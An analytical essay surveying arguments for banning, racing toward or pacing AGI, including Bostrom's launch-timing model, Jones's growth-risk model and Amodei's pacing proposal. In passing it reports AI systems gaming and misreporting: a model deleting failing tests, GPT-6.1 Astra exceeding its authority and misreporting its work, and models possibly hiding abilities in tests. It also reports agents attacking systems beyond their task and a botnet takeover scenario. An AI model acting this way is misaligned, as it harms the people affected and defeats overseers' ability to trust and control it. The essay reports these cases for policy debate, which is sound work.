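Several of Aguirre's objections apply even if developers solve alignment. In *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, another chapter of his essay, he describes how people could lose control of society without any machine rebelling. A chief executive whose competitors take advice from AGI has to do the same or fall behind. The advice is good but comes faster than anyone can check it, and eventually the executive only clicks "yes, go ahead". Generals and politicians face the same pressure, and in the end nobody can switch the systems off because everything depends on them.

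AGI could also concentrate power in very few people. Rulers and company owners now depend on officials, soldiers and employees, who can refuse to cooperate. An obedient AGI would do these people's work without refusing. Safeguards against misuse would not help much, because replacing workers would be a permitted use that companies sell the system for. A safeguard that blocks instructions for building a bomb, for example, would not stop an employer from replacing its accountants.

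Aguirre thinks a controllable AGI could make war more likely. If the United States seemed close to building one, China would have to consider what its rival might do with it, and might decide to sabotage or attack the project. The United States might do the same if China seemed close. Unless governments stop the race, Aguirre expects it to end in catastrophic conflict or with AI in charge.

Governments have ways to spread wealth and power more widely. Aguirre recommends some of them for a world of Tool AI, such as a public fund that owns shares in AI companies and pays everyone a dividend. He doubts they would be enough for AGI, because it would arrive too quickly for institutions to adapt. Because his objection is partly about speed, it supports a long delay better than a permanent ban.

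### Machines that might suffer

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has proposed a global moratorium, until at least 2050, on research that risks creating artificial consciousness. According to *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026), he fears a "second explosion of negative phenomenology", meaning a vast increase in the world's suffering. If a program could suffer, a company could run a million copies of it as easily as any other program, perhaps without knowing that they were suffering.

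Nobody knows whether a machine can be conscious. Metzinger's proposal requires only a real possibility that one can, and the judgement that its suffering would be bad enough to justify waiting. The proposal would not necessarily stop AGI, because developers could keep building a highly capable system if they had good grounds for thinking it felt nothing. They would have to abandon even a much less capable system if it might feel pain.

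Klotz adds that people who created a conscious, rational being could not treat it merely as a means to their own ends. Their duties to it would resemble those of parents, who bring a child into existence without its consent. Klotz also discusses the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who argues that people should not build machines to which they would have such obligations, partly because caring for the machines would take resources from those who already need care.

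A being that can suffer may also be able to enjoy its life, so creating an AI that might be conscious is not necessarily wrong. The moral concern is greater for commercial AI because developers would choose what it wants and how it spends its time, and would be under pressure to choose whatever made it most useful.

### Who has to prove what

Klotz's main argument disputes the common assumption that general intelligence is a great advantage because humans have it and dominate the planet. Humans have existed for only about 300,000 years, while horseshoe crabs have survived for some 450 million with hardly any brain. Mammals with larger brains are more likely to face extinction because they have longer pregnancies and fewer young. When an asteroid killed most species 66 million years ago, small animals with flexible diets were more likely to survive, but there is no sign that clever ones were.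 Humans have also invented, within about a century, several ways to destroy themselves.

If general intelligence is dangerous to whoever has it, aligning AGI with human wishes will not remove the danger. Klotz therefore appeals to the precautionary principle, the idea that people should not wait for scientific certainty before guarding against serious or irreversible harm. On this view, the burden of proof should be on those who want to build AGI to show that its risks are manageable.

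Klotz says that this does not mean prohibiting AGI. It changes what happens while the evidence is inconclusive. A drug regulator similarly keeps a new medicine off the market until the manufacturer has shown that it is safe enough. But if a government applied the rule to AGI and no company could satisfy it, the effect would be the same as a temporary ban. Much would depend on what counted as "manageable", and Klotz does not set a standard.

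The evolutionary evidence does not fully support Klotz's conclusion. Horseshoe crabs are a group of species, so comparing them with a single species exaggerates the difference. Humans are also the only example of a species with general intelligence, and they may yet use it to deflect an asteroid. Klotz acknowledges this last point and claims only that the value of general intelligence is an open question. Someone could reject the biological argument and still put the burden of proof on AI companies because they are creating the risk. Supporters of AGI can answer that delay also does harm, and that those who want to delay should have to justify it.

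### Whether tools would stay tools

Aguirre's alternative works only if tools do not become agents, and companies have strong reasons to make them agents. A tool that drafts a contract saves a lawyer an afternoon, but if it could also negotiate and file the contract, the client might not have to pay a lawyer at all. Miotti says the leading companies are already making AI as autonomous as they can, and Aguirre's own account of the chief executive shows why customers would buy autonomous systems.

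Autonomy is also easy to add. Aguirre would let developers combine limited models into a larger system that is both very general and very capable, as long as people stay in control of it. Such a system already has two of the three dangerous properties, and a user tired of approving each step could make it autonomous by writing a short program to approve them all.

If MIRI is right that finishing a long project takes the kind of persistence the chess engine Stockfish shows, an AI tool without that persistence can't finish one alone. People would have to plan the project and give the AI shorter tasks. Aguirre wants people in that role, but relying on them would make tools less attractive to anyone whose competitors had agents.

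Aguirre replies that governments can change which products are profitable. He proposes strict liability for companies whose systems combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, so that they would pay for any harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Makers of more limited systems would have a safe harbour from this liability. Suppose an agent would earn a company $50 million a year more than a tool, but has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage. The company's expected liability would be $100 million a year, so the tool would be more profitable. Aguirre would also have governments cap compute and require developers of the riskiest systems to show that they can control them before building or releasing them. He expects companies to still have an enormous industry in Tool AI.

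Liability would probably deter many ordinary harms. It works less well when the damage far exceeds what the company could pay, and it cannot work at all if no one survives to sue. For the worst cases, Aguirre's proposal has to rely on the caps and on approval in advance. It also has to keep powerful models from circulating freely, because someone who downloads one and automates the approvals at home may be impossible to find and unable to pay.

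## The case for building AGI without delay

Aguirre admits that people would wait longer for some cures if nobody built AGI, and he thinks they should wait. People who want AGI soon disagree with him for various reasons. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, which his firm a16z published, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) argues that the danger is imaginary. He writes that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and that it is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. This doesn't answer MIRI's argument, which doesn't depend on AI being alive.

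The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that people alive today may do best to accept a large risk of extinction to get superintelligence, because without it they will all die anyway. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* persuaded many people that AI could cause human extinction, and he still thinks it could.

### What delay costs

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If AGI led to medicine that prevented even a tenth of these deaths, each year of delay would mean about six million more deaths. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the number of lives lost to a ten-year delay at nearly a billion. That is too high, since only about 620 million people will die of any cause in a decade at the present rate.

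The essay is more convincing on why medicine might need AGI rather than just narrower AI. More money for medical research in 1925 would not have produced MRI scanners, because the scanners also needed technology from other industries, such as large plants for liquefying helium. For the same reason, the author doubts that a specialised system like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, could lead to a cure for ageing by itself, and argues that a cure would take general-purpose agents able to speed up the whole economy. The author concedes that the abilities that make such agents useful also make them dangerous. This is a good objection to Aguirre's claim that people would lose little by building only tools, though his Tool AI includes general systems working under human direction, which could do much more than AlphaFold.

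Andreessen calls developing AI a "moral obligation", mainly because human intelligence has produced nearly everything that separates modern life from subsistence farming, and AI would add to that intelligence. He also rejects the worry about jobs, arguing that when machines make goods cheaper, people spend what they save on other things, which creates new work. Even if AI replaced all existing labour, he argues, prices would fall almost to zero and entrepreneurs would invent new industries. But AGI could do the new jobs too. People would then benefit from the low prices only if they had some income other than wages, and Andreessen does not explain in this argument where that income would come from.

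### Bostrom's model

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery. A patient who refuses the operation will probably live for some months, with a small chance of dying each day. One who accepts may die on the operating table but could gain many years.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Launching increases life expectancy when

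(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

where *x* is the probability of failure. This is true for any *x* below about 97%. The result depends heavily on superintelligence ending ageing. If it gave people only 20 extra years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

In practice people could also launch later, after more safety research. Bostrom therefore adds a yearly risk of death before launch, *m*₀ = 1/40, and after a successful launch, *m*₁ = 1/1,400. The risk that the launch kills everyone starts at *p*₀ and falls at a continuous rate *r*. Life expectancy is then greatest if people wait for

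*T* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

years, or launch immediately if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. Suppose the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, so that *r* is about 0.105. The expression is then about 1.07, and the best wait is eight months. After that, another year of research would save less expected life than ordinary deaths would take away. Bostrom's results for other cases include these:

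| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

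The best wait is short when safety improves quickly, because the work is soon done, and also when it hardly improves, because waiting achieves little. The formula also implies that if the risk of everyone dying falls by 10% a year, launching is best for life expectancy once that risk reaches about 19%, however high it was to begin with.

Changing some assumptions greatly changes the best launch date. If people value each future year 3% less than the year before, centuries of extra life count for much less. With a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, they should then wait 29 years instead of launching immediately. But if life after AGI would also be twice as good, immediate launch is best again.

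The case for building AGI without delay also depends on how quickly safety improves. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* argues that a pause would hardly improve safety, because aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer through widespread use. On this view, developers learn about AI's faults by releasing it and fixing what goes wrong. The paper also finds no evidence that current models are only pretending to be well behaved. However, engineers can learn from a plane crash because it leaves most people unharmed, which might not be true of an AGI failure. An Anthropic model also deleted tests that its code could not pass, which shows that a system can look successful without doing what its developers want.

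Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI becomes possible, when researchers can study the real system and use it to help them. He summarises his approach, which is to develop AGI quickly and then pause before release, as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one version of his model, AGI would normally be ten years away and would carry an initial risk of 20%. In that case, people who could develop it immediately should do so and then wait 1.3 years before releasing it.

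That plan requires someone to stop when they are most tempted to continue. Bostrom notes that whichever company leads is only a few months ahead, so it could not wait 1.3 years without losing its lead. Governments would probably have to make its competitors wait too, perhaps at very short notice.

### Whose lives count

Bostrom counts only people who are alive now, an approach philosophers call a person-affecting view. He adopts it for this paper without claiming that it is the whole of morality. His 2003 essay *Astronomical Waste* took almost the opposite approach. It argued that even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction was worth more than saving billions of people through faster progress, because humanity might spread through space and produce more than 10²³ future lives.

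Supporters of prevention can therefore use Bostrom's earlier argument against his later one. A small addition to his simplest model shows how much the choice matters. Let *F* be the value of all future generations, measured in years of life for each person now alive, and suppose that extinction would destroy it but that otherwise it is safe. Launching immediately is then better than never launching only if

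*x* < 1,360 / (1,400 + *F*)

If future generations count for nothing (*F* = 0), the limit is Bostrom's 97%. If they matter as much as the 1,400 years each living person might gain, the limit is 49%. If *F* is 100,000 years, it is 1.3%, and with around 10²³ future lives it is practically zero.

*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* replies that an AI that killed humanity would survive and could build its own civilisation, so the future would not be empty. The essay also questions whether anyone can predict a policy's effects over billions of years, and notes that nobody decides housing policy or goes to war on that basis. The first reply will satisfy only people who would value such a civilisation about as much as a human one. The second is stronger, but the long-term effects of extinction are unusually easy to predict, because if everyone is dead in 2040, there will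 be no people in 2140.

That essay would support a one-year delay that reduced the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that reduced it by one. A rough count of lives supports both judgements if only the present generation matters. Deaths over a decade equal about 8% of the eight billion people now alive, so a ten-year delay would have to reduce the risk by about eight points to save more lives than were lost by waiting.

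In the comments on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic argued that existing people care whether humanity survives, and that governments plan for later generations when they bury nuclear waste. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on present citizens and come closer to serving them than to serving all possible future people. Both can be right, because people can care much less about the distant future than about their parents and still think extinction is far worse than the deaths of everyone now living.

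In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He doubts that ordinary people would accept a 20% or even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000, and thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom's results suggest that consent would be hard to obtain because people's interests differ. Those who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and may not live to see a later launch, while a healthy young person in a rich country can more safely wait. A vote would settle what most people want, but a dying patient who was outvoted could reasonably complain.

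### Growth and extinction

The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for becoming richer. In his basic model, AI raises consumption per person by a fraction *g* each year but has a probability *δ* of killing everyone in that year. Society should keep using it until

*v*(*c*) = *g* / *δ*

where *c* is consumption per person and *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life divided by *c*. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 by the usual estimates and consumption is about $40,000, so *v* is now about 6. As people get richer, *v* rises, because they have more to lose by dying and less use for extra money.

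If AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year with a 1% yearly risk of extinction, then *g*/*δ* is 10, and society should use AI until *v* has risen from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on γ, which describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

- If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, and *v* rises slowly. Consumption has to grow 55-fold for *v* to reach 10, which takes 40 years. The chance of extinction over that time is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three.
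- If γ is 2, then *v* = 7*c* − 1, with today's consumption counted as 1. Consumption has to grow by only 57%, which takes 4.5 years, and the chance of extinction is about 4%.

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, *g*/*δ* is 5. This is less than 6, so society should not use the AI at all, whichever value of γ is right. Jones describes his two risk figures as "completely made up", and the model's result depends heavily on them.

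When γ is 2, wellbeing from wealth has a ceiling. On the scale Jones uses, an average American is now at 6, and infinite wealth would raise them only to 7. In his second model, which has a single risk of extinction at the start, people should accept at most a 7% risk even for infinite consumption. The benefit of longer life has no such ceiling. If AI raises growth to 10% and also halves the death rate, the highest acceptable risk rises from about 5% to 29%. Jones and Bostrom therefore largely agree that longer life could justify a great risk. Someone who expects AGI to bring wealth but little extra life has much less reason to hurry.

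Counting future generations can raise or lower the acceptable risk in Jones's results. If AI improves only consumption, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as people give more weight to the future. If it also lengthens life, the acceptable risk can rise above 90%, because later generations would live longer too. But this calculation compares using AI with never having it. If people could get the same longer lives a few decades later at much lower risk, future generations would benefit from the delay.

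In both economic reasoning and Bostrom's model, a 10% chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same. Jones acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, a view that would lower the acceptable risk.

### Rivalry

A country that stops building AGI cannot be sure that others will stop. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, from Situational Awareness, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, because it would amount to billions of automated scientists and engineers. A country that falls behind in stealth aircraft can make up for it elsewhere, but he thinks one that falls behind in superintelligence could not. Andreessen regards Chinese dominance of AI as the greatest risk of all. According to *Marc Andreessen blasts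 AI moral panic* (Guzman, 2023), he wants Western AI to achieve "absolute global dominance". He sums up the aim as "We win, they lose." President Donald Trump has taken the same position. *Please don't win the AI race*, an essay that criticises this position, quotes him: "I'm here today to declare that America is going to win it."

Bostrom adds that a badly designed pause could leave development to less scrupulous companies and less cooperative states. A pause that exempted national security could move the work into military laboratories, with less public oversight and perhaps less competent safety research.

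Scott Alexander answers part of this argument in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025). He estimated that America had ten times as much compute as China, equivalent to a lead of one or two years, and that the safety laws then under discussion would add 1% or 2% to the cost of training. With those laws in place, America could still train a model about 9.8 times as large as China's best. Selling China advanced chips, which some opponents of safety laws supported, could reduce the compute advantage to about twofold. The lead in finished models now looks shorter than he thought, since the best open-weight models are Chinese and are only months behind. His calculation also doesn't support a ban, because a country that stopped alone would eventually lose any lead.

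Supporters of prevention therefore want every country to stop. PauseAI, a campaign group that Alexander quotes, says China must also sign the treaty it wants. If Miotti is right that nobody could control a superintelligence, the country that built it first would gain nothing, and each side would have a reason to sign. If the winner could control it, as Aschenbrenner assumes, the loser might attack first, as Aguirre fears. The rivalry argument justifies refusing to stop alone, but it justifies racing only if a treaty is unattainable and the winner can control what it has built. Some of the people running the race no longer seem sure that these conditions hold. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown that would include authoritarian governments as far as possible.

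### Inevitability

Some people think that nobody can stop AGI, so trying would only waste time. Kurzweil said much the same about Joy's proposal in 2000. According to Aktagon's summary, *Why AI Will Save the World* (2026), Andreessen argues that AI consists of mathematics and code, which nobody can contain the way governments contain plutonium.

This is true of a finished model but less true of making a new one, which requires scarce chips. Governments have restrained profitable or militarily useful technologies before, including biological weapons and human cloning. The argument from inevitability is also hard to reconcile with the argument from rivalry. If nobody can contain AI, America could not keep its own advances from China for long, so winning the race would bring only a brief advantage.

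*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* argues more cautiously that even a successful delay might only postpone a world run by AI, and that the delay's effects might disappear over the very long run. On this view, supporters of delay must show that it would permanently improve the future. But delay could do so without preventing AGI forever. If ten more years of research made the difference between AI that kills people and AI that does not, the effect would be permanent even though AGI still arrived.

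A failed halt could also make matters worse. Bostrom points out that chips and algorithms might keep improving while governments held AI back. When they lifted the halt, companies could use all the improvements at once, and AI would advance so suddenly that society would have little time to adapt. Scher and colleagues would try to prevent this by restricting research into better algorithms, but governments would then control what scientists may study.

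### Liberty

Andreessen's main objection to prevention is that kind of control. In Aktagon's summary, he argues that stopping AI would require totalitarian oppression, which would destroy the society it was supposed to protect. He would use existing laws against people who commit crimes with AI, and use AI to defend against them. In his own essay, he warns that restrictions tend to grow. He says social media companies began by removing content that nearly everyone wanted banned, then faced demands to suppress much more.

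He also suspects the motives behind regulation. During Prohibition in the United States, Baptists supported the ban on alcohol because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported it because they profited from illegal sales. Andreessen expects large AI companies to act like the bootleggers and use safety rules to keep out competitors. This is a serious objection to licences that only the largest companies can afford. It has less force against a ban on AGI, because the largest companies are trying to build it themselves.

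*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* takes a milder view, a "presumption of liberty", on which people should be free to innovate unless someone gives a good reason to stop them. Supporters of prevention can accept this and reply that a serious chance of killing everybody is such a reason. Bostrom worries that an international authority strong enough to enforce a halt everywhere might become oppressive, or might never allow AGI even after researchers had made it safe.

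Supporters of prevention reply that inspectors would watch chip factories and large data centres, and most people would never meet one. They add that an obedient AGI would also threaten liberty, by concentrating power. How intrusive enforcement became would depend largely on how much compute it took to train a dangerous system. If it took a hundred thousand specialised chips, governments could enforce the ban by watching a few hundred buildings. If better algorithms eventually let someone train one on a few ordinary computers, governments would have to monitor private homes or give up the ban.

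## The case for shaping AGI without banning it

Many people reject both a ban on AGI and an unrestrained race to build it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and wants companies to develop it more slowly. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor do not expect a sudden leap to superintelligence and would rather help society cope with AI than restrict who may build it.

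### Amodei's plan

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) on 12 September. He has personal reasons to want AI soon, since his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. But two things convinced him that companies must improve their models more slowly. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems unrelated to their task.

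Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Amodei worries about a more capable swarm that behaves just as badly. He thinks within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That puts the danger between March and September 2027. His warning resembles the timing argument, with hacking skill in place of primate-level intelligence, but he does not conclude that anyone should ban AGI.

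He proposes three steps. First, each leading company would admit independent evaluators to check that it keeps its safety promises and to examine both its finished products and how it trains its models. The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of progress. They would need their governments' help, because competitors that agree to hold back products may break antitrust law. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

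Amodei expects the last step to be difficult. He thinks the easiest agreement to reach would be a ban on plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself harder still. He compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with a deterrent. Missiles, however, are easier to count than software improvements.

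*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) describes pacing as choosing how fast AI develops, so that progress can speed up when institutions are coping and slow down when they are not. Leicht prefers this to a pause, because work might resume in worse conditions afterwards, but admits that nobody yet knows what pacing would involve. Proposed delays vary. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, would put off superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

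### Why Amodei would not stop

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes companies can make it safe. He says Anthropic would stop building AI if it ever stopped believing this.

Amodei also objects to treating AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how carefully people build it. Bostrom's model includes a rate at which the risk falls, but takes that rate as given. Amodei wants to increase that rate, and thinks that with the right choices the risk can become very small.

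Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Mowshowitz agrees that careless developers make the risk worse and that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems. He and Amodei disagree about whether the same kind of care would be enough for a superintelligence, and Anthropic's record with weaker models cannot settle that.

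Amodei justifies staying at the frontier with what he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field, and that a company can set an example to some extent without leading. Mowshowitz takes this admission as a reason not to race, because if a company in second place can still raise standards, Anthropic needs a better reason to push the frontier forward.

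### What the other companies agreed to and did

Support for a slowdown had been growing inside the companies for months. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case this becomes necessary, according to Fortune (2026). The signers included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Pachocki later went further, saying he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace until companies share safety standards (Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*).

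The heads of three rival companies quickly endorsed Amodei's essay, but only one made a commitment, and none specified how fast development should go. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said he would give outside evaluators the same access (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that the details needed refining but the "direction is correct" (Hindustan Times, 2026, *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*).

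Sam Altman of OpenAI told Fortune that a 10% risk of catastrophe was unacceptable, and that companies could not push capabilities much further without more progress on alignment and monitoring. He also hinted at a pact between the leading companies. Oreskovic (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*, notes that nobody had said whether the pact would mean a complete halt or a slowdown, or who would check that the companies complied.

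Sixteen days after Amodei's essay, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model fell just short of the bar for safety. Kanchwala (2026) writes in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that the model did worse than its predecessor on tests of whether it stayed within its authority and how it reported what it had done.

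OpenAI gave up a valuable product, so its promise of caution had some substance. But it soon released another model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A company that shelves a model can also still use it internally to help build the next one, which is the process Amodei most wants to slow.

On 30 November, Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and began moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the programs that detect misuse. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

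Critics doubt that companies can restrain themselves for long. Amodei compares his evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but Karpf points out in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that those supervisors matter because the government can punish the bank. Karpf adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing, which went ahead on 19 November. Anthropic does want legal force behind its proposals, and its policy chief has asked for a national law that would let the government block unsafe models. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, recommends measures similar to Amodei's use of evaluators.

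### Whether two weeks is enough

Anthropic also adopted a rule to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants a law that sets the wait at 60 to 90 days and lets a government agency extend it. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) links the gap between the two periods to pressure from investors and competitors.

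The waiting period is meant to draw a line somewhere in the range of ways AI can help build AI. Companies have used AI for years to filter data and make their chips run more efficiently, which worries hardly anyone. At the other extreme, a model would build its successor, which would build the next, without any person intervening or understanding the process. Amodei says that AI cannot do this yet but may be able to soon, and that any company would be unwise to let it.

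Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would add 84 days in total, supposing that AI goes through six more generations before people can no longer stop it. The same calculation for the law's 60 to 90 days gives 360 to 540 days, close to the extra "year or two" that Amodei says could greatly reduce the risk. The law might therefore provide the time he wants, which Anthropic's voluntary wait could not. Even these figures may be too high, because a company can continue its research with the previous model while it holds back the new one.

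Häggström thinks Anthropic should stop even if no one else does, since a company that may be about to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it. Anthropic argued in June that if one company paused alone, it would only change who leads, according to Quartz (2026). For example, if its closest rival were three months behind and kept its pace, Anthropic could delay the frontier by only about three months, even if it stopped forever. The case for stopping alone therefore depends on whether the shock would lead governments or other companies to act. People on Häggström's side think it might, and call their position "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness".

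### Saving the pause for later

Amodei thinks the pause some people demanded in 2023 made little sense, because developers would not have known what to do with the time. The models of that year could not act coherently on their own or deceive people in any significant way. Studying alignment on them, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

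By the same reasoning, the months just before AGI would be the most valuable time for a pause, much as Bostrom argues for pausing between development and release. A nearly finished AGI could do much of the safety research itself. Suppose that governments will accept a halt of one year in total. If AI now makes safety researchers 1.5 times as productive, a halt today gives them the equivalent of 18 months of unaided work. If it makes them five times as productive just before AGI, a halt at that point gives them 60 months. The later halt is the better choice if

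*q*₂ × *s*₂ > *q*₁ × *s*₁

where *s* is the gain in productivity, *q* is the chance that the halt takes place and holds, and the numbers 1 and 2 stand for the early and late halts. With these invented figures, the late halt is better if it is more than 30% as likely to succeed as the early one.

That may be too much to expect. Companies would have to stop when competition was fiercest, which is also the weakness of Bostrom's plan. Anthropic has already settled for a much shorter wait than its chief executive recommends. Governments would also have only a narrow window to notice and respond. If AI made all research four times as fast, the last year's work before AGI would take three months. Governments might not recognise the moment at all, since people disagree about whether AGI has already arrived.

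Control would also be at its weakest. During the halt, a company would hold, and rely on the work of, a model that was almost able to escape and that spies would badly want to steal. GPT-6.1 Astra did worse at staying within its authority and at reporting what it had done, which are among the worst faults a research assistant could have. People would have to check everything such a model produced, so it would raise productivity less than it first appeared to.

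Safety research is also hard to separate from other AI research. Anthropic's waiting period only bars researchers from using a new model to work on capabilities, so they can use it for safety research first. But a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful, and a company under pressure could describe much of its ordinary development as alignment research.

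Test results could trigger a pause, so that nobody has to guess the right moment. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposes that developers test their models for dangerous abilities and pause certain work whenever a model fails. Other developers would learn of the result and pause related work, and all would resume only after taking adequate precautions. This would work only if models did not hide their abilities during tests and competitors could legally stop together. Governments would need to arrange both the tests and the legal permission well in advance, so even people who favour a late pause have reason to start preparing now.

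### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect the last months before AGI to be a turning point. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet. These technologies transformed society, but the paper calls them "normal" because people adopted them gradually and stayed in control.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing better AI methods, developing useful products and adopting them. A laboratory can improve a model in months, but a hospital that wants to use it must test it, train staff, reorganize their work and settle who is liable for mistakes. Factory owners took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity, because they first had to redesign their buildings and production around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy for similar reasons, with adoption slowest where mistakes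 are most dangerous.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, meaning the ability to change the world. Humans became powerful mainly by building tools and institutions, and AI can strengthen those too. An AI that thinks better than an unaided person may therefore have little advantage over a team of people with good software. For example, they predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests. They expect supervising AI to become a growing share of human work, with help from audits, automatic shut-offs and strict limits on what each system can access.

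Their policy follows from this. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few approved companies, because such restrictions would be hard to enforce and a single failure could then affect everyone. They prefer resilience, meaning society's ability to prevent harm, limit it and recover from it. For instance, a model that writes a persuasive email has no way to distinguish a salesman from a fraudster, so they would put the main defence in the recipient's email filter. They would also have governments track how people use AI, collect reports of accidents and protect whistleblowers.

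This does not answer MIRI's argument if one system can become far more capable before anyone else has adopted it. Hospitals may take years to buy an AI, but the company that built it can use it in its own laboratory the same day. An AI that broke into computers would not need their owners to adopt it.

### Banning something that does not exist

Jerry Kaplan, who teaches the social and economic impact of AI at Stanford, takes a similar position in *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, subtitled "You can't ban something that doesn't exist." The article, published in Persuasion, replies to Andrea Miotti's call for a treaty. Kaplan argues that no test separates a superintelligence from current AI, or research that leads to one from research that does not. He says a government serious about a ban would have to stop all such research and withdraw today's best systems. Satellites would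 not help much, because a large data centre might be processing shopping orders or streaming films.

The objection about definitions is a good one against a law that simply forbids "superintelligence", but it does not rule out all bans made in advance. Lawmakers can describe the procedure for cloning a human being, so many countries have been able to prohibit it even though nobody is known to have done it. The compute limit that Scher and colleagues propose avoids the definition problem in the same way. But the limit would also stop some harmless research, so Kaplan is right that a ban would mean giving up more than its name suggests.

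Kaplan also denies that superintelligence would be dangerous in the way Miotti fears. He compares intelligence to beauty, which people judge but cannot measure on one scale. He accepts that AI can improve itself but says every such process reaches a limit, just as no browser can fetch a page before the user asks for it. He also says an AI has no goals beyond its instructions, so even a superintelligent one would "sit there waiting for some input from us".

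These points don't remove the danger. An AI could find flaws in software or design a virus whether or not anyone could measure its intelligence. Self-improvement must have a limit, but the limit could be far above human ability. Kaplan calls it a "bug" if an AI does something people didn't intend, and MIRI's argument is about that kind of bug in a system too capable for anyone to correct.

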